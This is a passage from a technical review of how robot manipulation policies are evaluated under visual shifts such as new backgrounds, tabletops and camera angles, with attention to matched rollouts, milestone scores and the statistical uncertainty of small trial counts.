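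Yao and colleagues emphasise how little GPT-6 Astra's success rate varied. Its best and worst groups were 6.6 points apart, compared with 11.5 for π0.5 and 16.9 for OpenWAM-α. But chance alone would produce a gap of about six points between the best and worst of four groups, given five rollouts per task in each group and GPT-6 Astra's success rates on the individual tasks. The results are therefore consistent with no sensitivity to the type of shift. GPT-6 Astra's gap is also hard to distinguish from InternW0-Δ's, which was 7.7 points. The contrast with OpenWAM-α is more convincing, because OpenWAM-α's success rate was 17 points lower with all three changes than with new backgrounds alone, while GPT-6 Astra's was less than five points lower.

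GPT-6 Astra has no retention figure because the study didn't test it in training scenes. It's also unclear what such a figure would mean. For the fine-tuned policies, a test texture is new compared with the thousands of demonstrations they were trained on. GPT-6 Astra had one demonstration per task and an enormous, undisclosed collection of pretraining images. In 31 of the 510 episodes, the demonstration came from the test scene itself, so the scene wasn't new.

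Yao and colleagues then let GPT-6 Astra hand control to a fine-tuned policy for up to 300 steps at a time. With InternW0-Δ available, its overall success rate rose to 56.0% and its score to 74.4. With π0.5, they rose to 53.0% and 69.2, but on new backgrounds success fell slightly, from 50.8% to 50.0%, and the score from 69.2 to 68.9. The combination solved some background episodes that GPT-6 Astra had failed on its own, but failed 22 that GPT-6 Astra had solved. In over half of the newly failed episodes with new backgrounds or all three changes, the trouble began when an object slipped from GPT-6 Astra's own grasp, which suggests a problem with handling objects more than with recognising them against a new wall.

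A month later, the same team reported much higher results in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra practised each task in up to 15 training episodes and rewrote a set of notes after each episode. The notes stayed fixed during the test. The success rate rose to 81.7% and the score to 91.2, both the highest on EBench. Success improved most on the four tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, from 11.3% to 82.5%.

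Something other than the notes may explain part of the overall rise, because the 46.7% baseline comes from the October study. For episodes with all three changes, the November study includes a new run without the notes, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 46.2% in October. One known difference is that the description of the demonstration contained coordinates in October but not in November. Compared with the November run, the notes raised success on these episodes by 20.7 points, to 81.5%, instead of 35.3.

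In that newer comparison, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 76.8 to 89.3, almost exactly what the formula predicts if the failed rollouts got no further than before. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, using the notes that GPT-6 Astra had written, succeeded more often and also got further when it failed. Its success rate rose from 23.8% to 53.8%, its score from 37.8 to 71.7, and q from 0.18 to 0.39. The overall success rate of 81.7% combines all four groups of test episodes, so it doesn't show whether the notes help specifically with a new wall or only make the robot better at the task.

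## Finding where shifted rollouts fail

EBench's two averages give q, the mean score of the failed rollouts, but q doesn't show at which stage a robot failed, or whether a rollout that failed in front of a new wall would have succeeded in front of the old one. Two studies kept the kind of records needed to answer such questions. The Toyota Research Institute scored real and simulated rollouts by milestones, and RoboCasa-Shift ran the same simulated rollouts with and without a change. Both are useful here mainly for their methods, because neither isolates the effect of the background. Toyota's simulated tests changed it together with the lighting and the cameras, and RoboCasa-Shift didn't change it.

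### Toyota's blind trials

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on many tasks makes a policy better at a single one. They pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of over 500 of Toyota's own tasks, and then fine-tuned it on one task. They compared it with a policy that had the same architecture but was trained only on that task's demonstrations. Both policies used an image encoder from CLIP, so the comparison tests the effect of pretraining on robot data rather than on images.

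Each policy ran 50 rollouts per task and condition on real two-armed robots, or 200 in simulation. On the real robots, the evaluators didn't know which policy was running. They set up one arrangement of objects, ran every policy on it in random order, and restored the arrangement between runs by matching the live camera view to a stored picture. This way, changes in daylight would affect all the policies about equally.

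Besides the success rate, Barreiros and colleagues report a progress score called task completion, the share of a task's milestones that the robot reached. The simulator checks milestones automatically. On real robots, the evaluator answers a yes-or-no question about each one. Setting a breakfast table has 12 milestones, including opening the cabinet and pouring the cereal into the bowl.

### What the shifted scenes contained

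The five complex simulated tasks all take place in one kitchen scene. Its shifted version has a new tabletop texture, an extra light source, different camera positions and lens settings, and a new environment map (an image of the surroundings that lights the scene). No result separates the effects of these changes. In LIBERO-Plus, new camera views lower most models' performance far more than new textures do, so the tabletop may account for little of any drop. The shifted versions of two of Toyota's other three simulated scenes keep the original tabletop texture.

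The real-robot tests either added new objects and clutter or moved the task to a robot station absent from its fine-tuning data. A different station may have a different backdrop, but its cameras and robot set-up also differ. Barreiros and colleagues chose these shifts after informal trials and avoided kinds of change that made too many rollouts fail, so their results don't show how the policies cope with the hardest changes.

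### One task by success rate, four by completion

The table counts the complex tasks on which the pretrained policy was better than the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin.

| Test | By success rate | By task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots, original conditions | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, original conditions | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, shifted conditions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

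The benefit of pretraining seems to mostly disappear under shift when measured by success rate, but not when measured by task completion. Success rates on these tasks were low in the original scenes and lower still in the shifted ones, which left little room for a difference between the policies to appear.

A made-up task with six stages shows how this happens. Suppose one policy completes each stage it reaches 80% of the time and another 70% of the time. They then succeed in 26% and 12% of rollouts, a clear difference of about 52 successes to 24 if each policy runs 200 rollouts. A new scene lowers the stage rates to 50% and 40%. The success rates fall to 1.6% and 0.4%, or about three successes to one, a difference that could easily be chance. The first policy is still ten percentage points better at every stage, and the mean progress scores, 16% and 11%, differ by about 2.7 standard errors,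 which is enough to separate the policies.

If one policy never succeeds, the other needs at least six successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small counts. Six successes is a 3% success rate with 200 rollouts per policy, but 12% with 50. If neither policy ever succeeds, their success rates can't distinguish them, no matter how many rollouts there are.

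On 16 shorter simulated tasks, by contrast, the number with a significant difference in success rate rose from three in the original scenes to ten in the shifted ones. The pretrained policy's overall lead also widened, which is better evidence of robustness because the count depends on how often the policies succeed as well as on how well they withstand the change.

Task completion can also give credit for very little. In one of the kitchen tasks, the robot must turn a large container upside down, and touching it with both hands earns two of the six milestones. A policy that always touched the container with both hands but never tipped it would score 33%.

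The score also doesn't always show where a rollout stopped. The dataset that Barreiros and colleagues released in 2026 gives the share of milestones reached in each rollout, but not which ones. When the robot turns the container, the order of the milestones makes it fairly clear which ones it reached. When it sorts fruit and vegetables into two containers, two milestones out of five could mean that it put away one fruit, or that it picked up a fruit and a vegetable and put away neither. The simulator's logs record every milestone throughout the rollout, so researchers could use them to tell these cases apart.

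Watching the rollouts revealed a failure that can't be identified from either average. On the task of turning a cup upside down in the original scene, the pretrained policy never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 rollouts. Barreiros and colleagues did not see this freezing in the shifted scene. They traced this kind of hesitation partly to demonstrations that begin with the arm still. A shift can therefore remove one cause of failure while adding others, and the change in success rate combines these effects.

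The time limit also affects the success rate. On the real robots, evaluators let a rollout continue as long as the robot was making progress, and the pretrained policy turned a mug upright in 88% of rollouts. Under the simulator's fixed time limit, only 50% of the same rollouts would have succeeded. With a strict limit, hesitation caused by a new background could be mistaken for a large loss of ability.

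### Errors in the human scores

People other than the original evaluators rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot rollouts, some from earlier rounds of testing. Their judgments differed from the original ones in 2.31% of cases for success and 6.25% for individual milestone questions. In a set of 50 rollouts, that would mean about one disagreement over success.

The second figure is more of a problem for locating failures. With 12 questions per rollout, a 6.25% disagreement rate would leave at least one disputed answer in about 54% of rollouts, if the disagreements were independent and spread evenly. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but one wrong answer can move the apparent point of failure from the last stage to the first.

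Sampling error is usually larger than either. On their project page, Barreiros and colleagues give a typical 95% confidence interval of 20 to 30 percentage points for a success rate based on 50 rollouts, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. The intervals and statistical tests apply only to the particular trained policies tested, and training the same policy again could give a different result.

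### The same rollout with and without a change

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the noise by matching rollouts. They tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA, on household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator. To avoid success rates near zero, they screened 16 tasks and kept the four on which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unshifted rollouts. The study covers only this policy because two other VLAs rarely succeeded on these tasks, one in 1 of 40 rollouts and the other in 2 of 40.

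For each task, Wang and colleagues fixed 20 starting situations and ran each one 13 times. They left one run unchanged, and in each of the other 12 they made one of four changes at one of three strengths. The changes were dimming the lights, turning the external cameras, moving the robot's base and blurring the images. The surfaces and scenery stayed the same.

The two rollouts in a matched pair have the same objects in the same positions, the same instruction and the same random seed for the policy. GR00T builds its actions from random noise, and when Wang and colleagues left that noise uncontrolled, the policy produced different actions in identical scenes. With a shared seed, it repeated the same actions, so any difference within a pair must start with the change to the scene.

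Each pair has four possible outcomes. The robot can succeed twice, fail twice, succeed only in the original scene, or succeed only in the changed one. If N₁₀ pairs succeed only in the original scene and N₀₁ only in the changed one, then over N pairs the success rate falls by

(N₁₀ − N₀₁) / N.

The two kinds of reversal cancel out in this formula. When the cameras turned by up to 2°, the success rate stayed at 73.8%, although 8 of the 80 outcomes changed, four from success to failure and four from failure to success.

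Most of the 80 situations kept their outcome. If outcomes in the two scenes had been unrelated, about 31 would have differed at these success rates. The eight reversals don't mean that the policy is especially sensitive to the camera, because a tiny difference in the images can change the outcome of a rollout that was already borderline.

This is also why matching makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval for the change in success ran from a gain of 6.3 points to a loss of 7.5. Two unmatched sets of 80 rollouts with the same success rate would have given an interval about twice as wide, and reaching the same precision would have taken roughly four times as many rollouts.

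*Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, another 2026 study, extends matching to comparisons between policies by testing six policies from the same starting states and under the same changes, with 8,400 changed rollouts for each policy. Its six kinds of change include lighting and camera position but not the background.

### The first incomplete stage

To locate failures, Wang and colleagues divided each task into two or three ordered subgoals. For soaking a pan, the pan must be in the sink, then the sponge must be too, and then the water must be running. A program called StageTracker checks the current subgoal at every step and moves to the next once the robot meets it. A subgoal stays completed even if the robot later undoes it, for example by taking the pan out of the sink. The first subgoal not completed by the end of the rollout shows roughly where the robot failed.

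They applied this to the pairs in which the robot succeeded in the original scene and failed in the changed one. The last column below is the share of these new failures that happened before the robot reached the first subgoal.

| Change | Fall in success rate | Successes that became failures | Failures that became successes | New failures before the first subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras turned up to 2° | 0 | 4 | 4 | 25.0% |
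| Cameras turned up to 6° | 0.188 | 21 | 6 | 19.0% |
| Light blur | 0.188 | 22 | 7 | 36.4% |
| Medium blur | 0.513 | 44 | 3 | 59.1% |
| Heavy blur | 0.738 | 59 | 0 | 100% |

The 6° camera change and the light blur both lowered the success rate by 0.188, but their first-stage failure rates were 19.0% and 36.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that equal drops can come from failures at different stages of the task. They are right about the principle, but these two conditions are weak evidence for it, because the percentages stand for 4 failures out of 21 and 8 out of 22. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The trend across the three levels of blur is much clearer. As the blur increased, the policy failed more often and earlier, and at the heaviest blur it never completed a first subgoal.

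The first unmet subgoal isn't necessarily where the rollout started to go wrong. A robot that turned on the water but never moved the pan would get no credit, because the pan comes first in the list. The subgoals are also coarse. "Pan in sink" covers the approach, grasp, lift and release, so a missed grasp and a dropped pan look the same. In some pan rollouts, the robot met all three subgoals but still failed the task's official success test.

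Other studies record events or behaviour instead of stages. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) logs the first wrong-object grasp, drop or stall in each failed rollout. This could distinguish missing the pan from dropping it, though the labels come from automatic rules that nobody checked by hand.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports what π0.5 did in 381 rollouts after targeted changes to tasks, such as swapped objects. The robot followed a behaviour familiar from the demonstrations in 69% of them, and followed the changed requirement or came close in only 27%. If a new tabletop made a robot carry out a different task smoothly from start to finish, a stage tracker would record a failure at the first stage but not the reason for it.

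### Fewer trials with partial credit

Milestones can also reduce the number of rollouts needed to tell two policies apart. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1 and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It starts with an evidence value X₀ = 1 and updates it after each pair of rollouts:

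Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × (1 + ξₙ(bₙ − aₙ)),

where aₙ and bₙ are the scores of the old and new policies, and ξₙ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the test chooses from earlier results. With a weight of 0.5, the evidence grows by 20% if the new policy scores 0.4 more than the old one, and shrinks by 20% if it scores 0.4 less.

Researchers declare the new policy better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected factor at each step is at most 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of X ever reaching 20 to 5%. Researchers can therefore check the result after every trial without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

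Under this formula, low success rates waste trials when the test uses success alone. If both policies fail, aₙ and bₙ are both zero and the evidence doesn't change. With progress scores, the same two failures count as evidence if one policy got further than the other.

Snyder and colleagues tried this on data from RoboArena, where evaluators had recorded both success and a progress score for every rollout. Using the progress scores, N-SCORE separated four policies after 1,419 trials. STEP, the most efficient success-only test they compared, took 1,979 trials and still failed to separate two of the policies. N-SCORE needed fewer trials partly because it is a better test, since WSR, an older method, took 1,881 trials with the same progress scores and also left two policies unseparated.

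The savings in rollouts were larger on Toyota's five complex simulated tasks, where N-SCORE used 598 rollouts with task completion and STEP used 1,280 with success. On the five complex real-robot tasks, N-SCORE used 286 and STEP used 376.

Partial credit doesn't always make it easier to tell two policies apart. If every failed rollout earns the same credit q, the gap between the policies and the random variation both shrink by the factor 1 − q, so the score is no more informative than success. If failed rollouts earn varying credit but the average is the same for both policies, the score adds noise and separates them less well. The shelf-stocking robot of Alvarez and colleagues may be an example, since its failed rollouts got about as far in new conditions as in familiar ones. If a new background mainly spoils the last stage, the drop may show up sooner in the success rate.

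### A matched test for a new tabletop

A test that changes only the background could combine these methods. LIBERO-Plus would be a convenient starting point because it already has new textures for its tasks, and Fei and colleagues illustrate typical failures under each kind of change. A matched version would run each starting situation twice with the same seed, camera and lights, and change only the image on the tabletop between runs, keeping the tabletop's height and friction the same.

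Suppose 100 such pairs produce 75 successes on the original table and 65 on new ones. With unmatched rollouts, a ten-point drop could be due to chance. With matched rollouts, if 15 successes became failures and only five failures became successes, the drop would be significant at the 5% level, because 20 reversals would rarely split so unevenly if both directions were equally likely. Rerunning the original scene with a different seed would show how many outcomes change even when the tabletop stays the same.

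The number of tabletops in the 100 pairs would also matter. If every pair uses the same checked cloth, the results show only how the policy performs on that cloth. Five pairs on each of 20 tabletops would give better evidence about new tabletops in general, but the analysis would have to account for pairs on the same tabletop having similar results.

Snyder and colleagues caution that their test assumes independent trials, and that running two policies in the same situation can make their scores correlated. But the expected factor in N-SCORE depends only on the difference between the two average scores, so correlation within a pair doesn't raise the false-alarm limit as long as the pairs are independent. To test one policy on two tabletops, researchers would let bₙ be its score on the original tabletop and aₙ its score on the new one.

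The milestones should be fine enough to separate the likely causes of failure. If the task is to move a can, they might be the gripper above the can, the fingers around it, the can off the table and the can at its goal. A new tabletop should cause failures mostly before the grasp, and a new wall mostly after the lift. If a new wall causes missed grasps instead, the policy may have been using the old wall as a landmark.

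Pairs that fail on both tabletops deserve the same attention, though Wang and colleagues' analysis of new failures leaves them out. If a robot drops the can near its goal on the original tabletop but never finds the can on the new one, it has performed worse even though its success rate hasn't changed.

Nobody can repeat a rollout exactly on a real robot. With Toyota's bundles, the closest substitute, evaluators would set up one arrangement of objects and run each policy on both tablecloths in random order. Changing the cloth means lifting every object off the table, so they would need the stored picture to put everything back. They could stay unaware of which policy was running, but anyone scoring the rollout would see the cloth, so it is more important to write down what counts as a completed milestone before the first trial.

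## New backgrounds on real robots

In 2023, Xie and colleagues put the same patterned paper on a real robot's work surface in some trials and on the clear partition behind it in others. The robot's success rate was 92% in the original scene, 89% with the paper on the partition and 53% with it on the work surface. The reported drops were small in several later real-robot tests, but those tests replaced different parts of the scene, and some had too few trials to detect anything but a very large drop.

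### The same paper on the wall and on the table

The robot has one arm, a wheeled base and cameras in its head. It stands at a cabinet top and picks up the object named in the instruction, such as a can or a bag of chips. Its policy uses a network called RT-1 and learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations of 13 skills. The demonstrations came from three tables in three locations, all with the same camera angle. Xie and colleagues changed one factor at a time and ran 12 trials for each new setting.

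| Change | New settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractor objects | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 2 | 45.8% |

The robot succeeded in 32 of 36 trials with new backgrounds and 19 of 36 with new table textures, with 12 trials per setting. Chance would very rarely produce such a large difference. The order of the three mildest changes is much less certain, since three more failures with new backgrounds would have lowered their success rate to that of distractors.

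Covering the table and the partition together gave 55.6%, no worse than covering the table alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that most pairs of changes don't compound. This pair was a weak test of that conclusion, because the new background lowered the result by only three points by itself.

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulator, Factor World, where the floor serves as the background. They trained small policies on 5, 20, 50 or 100 scenes with different textures, lighting and positions, then tested them in 100 scenes with new values of one factor. New table textures again caused a larger drop than new backgrounds. But new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors, whereas on the real robot they were the easiest change. The researchers suggest this is because the real demonstrations varied more in background than in lighting or distractors. In the simulator,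 raising the number of training scenes from 5 to 100 without adding demonstrations cut the largest drop for any factor from 40 points to under 10.

Adding varied demonstrations helped the real robot too. Only 35% of its demonstrations came from the kind of setting used in the test, and the rest showed other work, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained without the other work did about as well in the original scene but much worse after the changes. Xie and colleagues instead held the total number of demonstrations fixed, so those from other settings replaced relevant ones. This mix gave no clear advantage, and with new distractors it lowered success from 75.0% to 44.4%.

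### What twenty trials can rule out

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot that works alongside a person in front of a new background. They fine-tuned π0.5 on about 200 demonstrations per task, all from one laboratory. They then surrounded the workspace with a nature scene that hid the laboratory from every camera but left the tabletop unchanged. In one task, the robot sorts cans while the person clears other rubbish from the same table. It succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with each background. In another, the robot puts a bread roll into the container that the person points to. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the original background and 13 of 20 with the new one.

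These results are compatible with no effect, but also with a large one. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The simplest formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate in n trials, works badly for small samples. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a range of zero width. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate p that satisfies

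|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z = 1.96. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is about 43% to 82% for 13 successes in 20 trials, and 84% to 100% for 20 successes in 20 trials.

A drop is even harder to estimate, because the rates before and after the change are both uncertain. By Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, the change on the can-sorting task could be anything from a gain of 27 points to a loss of 27. Pooling the two tasks only narrows this range to between a gain of 18 and a loss of 22. Even if the backdrop had reduced the successes from 13 to 6, the difference would have narrowly missed significance at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55%, a team would need about 370 trials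 with each background. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports counts and Wilson intervals for its real-robot camera tests, which at least lets readers see this uncertainty.

The one lost success on the bread task is no larger than the variation between training runs. When Song and colleagues retrained the policy on images with blurred faces, the number of successes on each of six tasks changed by at most one in 20 trials. Changing the colour of the human partner's clothing had a larger apparent effect, lowering the average success rate over those tasks from 75.8% to 65.0%. With 120 trials per condition, this drop is not quite statistically significant in a simple comparison.

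Song and colleagues note that the backdrop test measures sensitivity to the background's appearance and doesn't demonstrate transfer to a new environment, because the tabletop stayed the same. The robot's two wrist cameras, which mostly capture the tabletop up close, probably also helped it cope with the change of backdrop.

### Dark floors and a white floor

In *SEVO*, Fang, Zhuang and Miao (2026) ran 100 trials per condition with a cheap arm on a wheeled base picking up transparent water bottles, which make a background test demanding because the surroundings show through them. SEVO shines a red lamp on the bottle and overlays yellow on the pixels that a detector identifies as bottle. It also varies the surroundings during the demonstrations. The team recorded them all in one room with a dark floor, but changed the backdrops, floor coverings, clutter and lighting, and had people walk through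 the scene.

The researchers trained two policies, ACT and SmolVLA. SmolVLA is a compact VLA whose image encoder stays frozen. The "ordinary" versions in the table had no lamp, overlay or varied surroundings.

| Policy | Training room | New rooms, dark floors | New room, white floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with SEVO | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| SmolVLA with SEVO | 83% | 75% | 5% |
| Ordinary ACT | 75% | 30% | 0% |
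| Ordinary SmolVLA | 70% | 35% | 0% |

Fang and colleagues identify varied backgrounds in the demonstrations as the main source of the improvement. They averaged success rates over the training room and the new rooms with dark floors. Removing the variation lowered ACT's average by 9 points when the policy had the yellow overlay but no lamp, and by 21 points when it had the lamp but no overlay. SmolVLA's average fell by 10 and 23 points in the same two conditions. The overlay may partly substitute for varied demonstrations, because a yellow bottle stands out on almost any floor.

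These gains may not come from varied backgrounds alone, because the demonstrations also varied in lighting and clutter. The size of the gains is also uncertain because the results for ordinary ACT are inconsistent. Its success rates in the table average 52.5%, but Fang and colleagues give 63% in the comparison of ingredients, and the two figures should be the same.

Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse on the white floor to the lack of pale floors in the demonstrations. A separate policy trained on 80 demonstrations from that laboratory could grasp the bottle there, so the floor didn't make the task impossible. The varied demonstrations seem to have prepared the policy for other dark floors, but not for floors in general.

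In a 2023 real-robot experiment by Xie and colleagues, changes to the camera angle and the table texture caused the largest drops in performance, and changes to the background caused the smallest. Fang and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that new backgrounds and table textures cause the largest drops.

### Training in many scenes

*MotionTrans* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also trained a policy with varied scenes. The policy learned 15 tasks from people wearing virtual-reality headsets and 15 others from robot demonstrations. Each human task came from at least four scenes. The robot then attempted 13 of the human tasks, ten times each, at a green table that appears in about half of the robot data. It succeeded in 23% of rollouts, and its average progress score was 0.49 out of 1.

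Yuan and colleagues report that success rates and task scores both fell only slightly in a new scene. They report the same after fine-tuning the policy on 20 robot demonstrations per task, all from the green table, though the policy had already trained in other scenes before that.

With so few successes, the progress score depends mostly on the failed rollouts. If every success earns full marks, the failed rollouts at the green table averaged about 0.34. Halving the success rate without changing that average would lower the score only from 0.49 to 0.42. A background that hides the object from the policy should lower the score more. Most tasks award one or two of the eight available points for reaching towards the object, and a robot that can't find it would lose those points and nearly all the later ones.

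*SUGARv2* trained humanoid policies in simulation with random backgrounds, materials and lighting. New simulated backgrounds lowered their mean success rate from 91.0% to 86.9%. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for moving an object into a basket on the same table to 6.5 points for carrying a basket to a target area. On a physical humanoid, the policies succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts without training on real images. The real surroundings were new to them, but so were the robot's physics and camera images. The effect of the real surroundings is unknown because no test compared two real backgrounds.

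### Backdrop, surface and variety

Recent papers still use the label "unseen background" for different kinds of change. Song and colleagues use it for a backdrop around a familiar table, while *DIVA* (2026) uses it for a new tabletop and *Track4Action* (2026) for a new tablecloth. The "unseen" test in *Where Success Breaks* (2026) changes the tablecloth, the background, the lighting and the object positions together.

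In *Track4Action*, a policy trained with a 3D tracker succeeded in 70% of trials on a new tablecloth, while a policy trained without one succeeded in 30%. If each rate comes from ten trials, as in the paper's main results, the 95% Wilson intervals are 40% to 89% and 11% to 60%. They overlap so much that the tracker's benefit on new tablecloths is uncertain.

The next table sorts the clearest real-robot results by what changed. The interval applies to the success rate after the change.

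| Test | What changed | Surroundings in training | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, can sorting | Backdrop | One laboratory | 65% → 65% | 43–82% |
| Xie and colleagues | Partition | Three locations | 92% → 89% | 75–96% |
| Xie and colleagues | Work surface | Three tables | 92% → 53% | 37–68% |
| Fang and colleagues, ordinary ACT | Room, with another dark floor | Not varied | 75% → 30% | 22–40% |
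| Fang and colleagues, ACT with SEVO | Room, with another dark floor | Varied, all dark floors | 95% → 85% | 77–91% |
| Fang and colleagues, ACT with SEVO | Room, with a white floor | Varied, all dark floors | 95% → 10% | 6–17% |

Much of the contrast with simulation comes from which part of the scene changed. Many of the simulated policies that collapsed, including those that Jones and colleagues and Chapin and colleagues reported, were trained on a single table and failed when the table under the object changed. Real robots can fail in the same way, as the DINOv2 policy did on Chapin and colleagues' physical arm, so small drops after a new backdrop don't suggest that real robots are safe from these failures.

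Variety in training also matters, but its effect is harder to isolate. Fang and colleagues' ordinary policies lost at least half of their successes in new rooms with dark floors, while Song and colleagues' policy, fine-tuned in one laboratory, went from 27 successes in 40 trials to 26 with a new backdrop. The new rooms were a harsher test because they changed the floor, lighting and furniture together. Pretraining may have helped π0.5, but SmolVLA was also pretrained, and the success rate of its ordinary version still fell from 70% to 35%.

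Some results fit neither explanation well. On LIBERO-Plus, new textures barely affected some large models and severely degraded others, so differences between the models matter too. Fei and colleagues also found a large drop when they changed the background in their real-robot cookie test. The choice of tests may also make real robots look more robust than they are. Toyota's researchers left out the hardest changes, and other teams may do the same without reporting it.
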